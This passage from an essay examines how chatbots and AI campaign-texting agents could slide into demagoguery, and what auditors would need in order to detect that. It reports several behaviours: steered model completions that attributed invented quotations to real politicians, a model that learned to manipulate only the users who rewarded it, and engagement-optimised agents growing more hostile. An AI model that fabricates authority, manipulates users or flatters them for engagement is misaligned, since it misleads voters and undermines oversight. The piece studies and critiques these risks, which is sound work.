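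At the 18th layer, the classifier gave a random Republican tweet a more Republican score than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. These are different measures, and the classifier had learned from labelled examples, but the gap suggests the model holds more partisan information than its answers show.

Tam then changed the numbers along this partisan direction while the model completed 150 political sentences. The model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when Tam pushed it one way, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam pushed it the other way. The second completion attributed to a Republican congressman a quotation that Tam could not trace. Other completions also attributed invented statements to real politicians and doctors.

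Steering the model did not always work. Pushing it to the right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare, and pushing it to the left produced one against expanding the Supreme Court. Removing the partisan direction made some completions neutral, but others still had a partisan lean.

Tam's experiment shows that someone who controls a model can push it towards alarm and invented authority without retraining it or writing a revealing instruction. Tam presents the direction as part of how a model mirrors its users, but the experiment used politicians' tweets and deliberate interference, so it doesn't show that the model tailors its answers to real users this way.

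### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Unlike most chatbot companies, political campaigns have a motive to persuade voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters before the midterms. Campaigns load the agents with approved material and tell them how to engage voters, sometimes with the aim of changing their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the technology even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

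A human usually writes and sends a campaign's first text, and an AI agent takes over when somebody replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which runs such agents, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would have conversations of that length with between 500 and 2,000 of them. Santalucia said some people talk to the agent for hours.

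These agents lack some of the restraints on an ordinary chatbot. They choose the subject, and because they speak for a candidate, they have supporters and an opponent to attack. The survey experiments suggest that supporters are the most receptive to populist wording.

But campaigns don't seem to be optimizing the agents the way El and Zou did. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes models trained on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, which would make the agent about as demagogic as the candidate. NPR reports that the agents also collect information on voters' concerns, which campaigns use to shape later messages. That is a feedback loop, but people still decide how to use the information.

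A vendor could train its agent on the replies it receives. Because ballots are secret, the vendor would have to replace votes with something it can observe, such as long conversations, promises of support or donations. These would come from the small minority who answer political texts, so an enthusiastic few could make the agent more hostile even if most recipients disliked the hostility.

Outsiders would struggle to notice this because candidates are reluctant to say that they use the technology, which Santalucia attributed to competition and uncertain public opinion. NPR reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell recipients when they are texting with a virtual assistant. Recipients would learn from such a notice that the sender is a machine, but not what its operator rewards it for.

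### From private agreement to a public enemy

A chatbot that agrees privately with each user may strengthen many resentments, but a demagogue gets people to blame the same enemy and lets them know that they are not alone. Several changes could bring private agreement closer to demagogy. The chatbot could name an enemy before the user does, or an operator could name one in a single line of instructions. If most users shared a resentment, agreeing with each of them would spread a single message, as in the experiments that trained models on one party's feedback. The chatbot could also urge users to act together or write posts for them to publish on social media, where ranking would influence how far the posts spread.

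The first change is the easiest to measure. Researchers could compare how often a chatbot blames a group unprompted with how often it does so after the user has blamed that group. A high rate only after the user has done so would point to sycophancy. If the chatbot blamed the same group unprompted with users of every political persuasion, it would be behaving like a demagogue, whatever the cause.

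### What outsiders would need to see

Repeated testing requires the least access, since it needs only the public product. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes asking chatbots the same wide range of questions daily or weekly, which would reveal changes that companies don't announce. Timoneda found such a change in Grok. An earlier version accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while a newer one accommodated only conservatives.

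Scripted questions would miss behaviour that depends on a user's history, so auditors also need real accounts, and many more of them than the Princeton study used. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who rewarded it. A sample of 160 people would contain about three such users, too few to detect the pattern reliably.

Even a large collection of conversations can't establish that optimizing for engagement caused the chatbots' responses. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of how they shape political answers, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an answer results from training, instructions or a filter. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* makes a similar point about advertising: without access to the training data or process, users can't check whether a company has adjusted answers to favour a product.

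To identify the cause, auditors would need to know which user signals a company rewards and how heavily it weights each one. They would also need samples of the political replies that those signals favoured and rejected, so they could score them for scapegoating and exaggerated threats. Records of A/B tests would show whether the company had released a more hostile version because people used it more. For campaign agents, auditors would need the operator's instructions, the conversations, and any data used to retrain the model.
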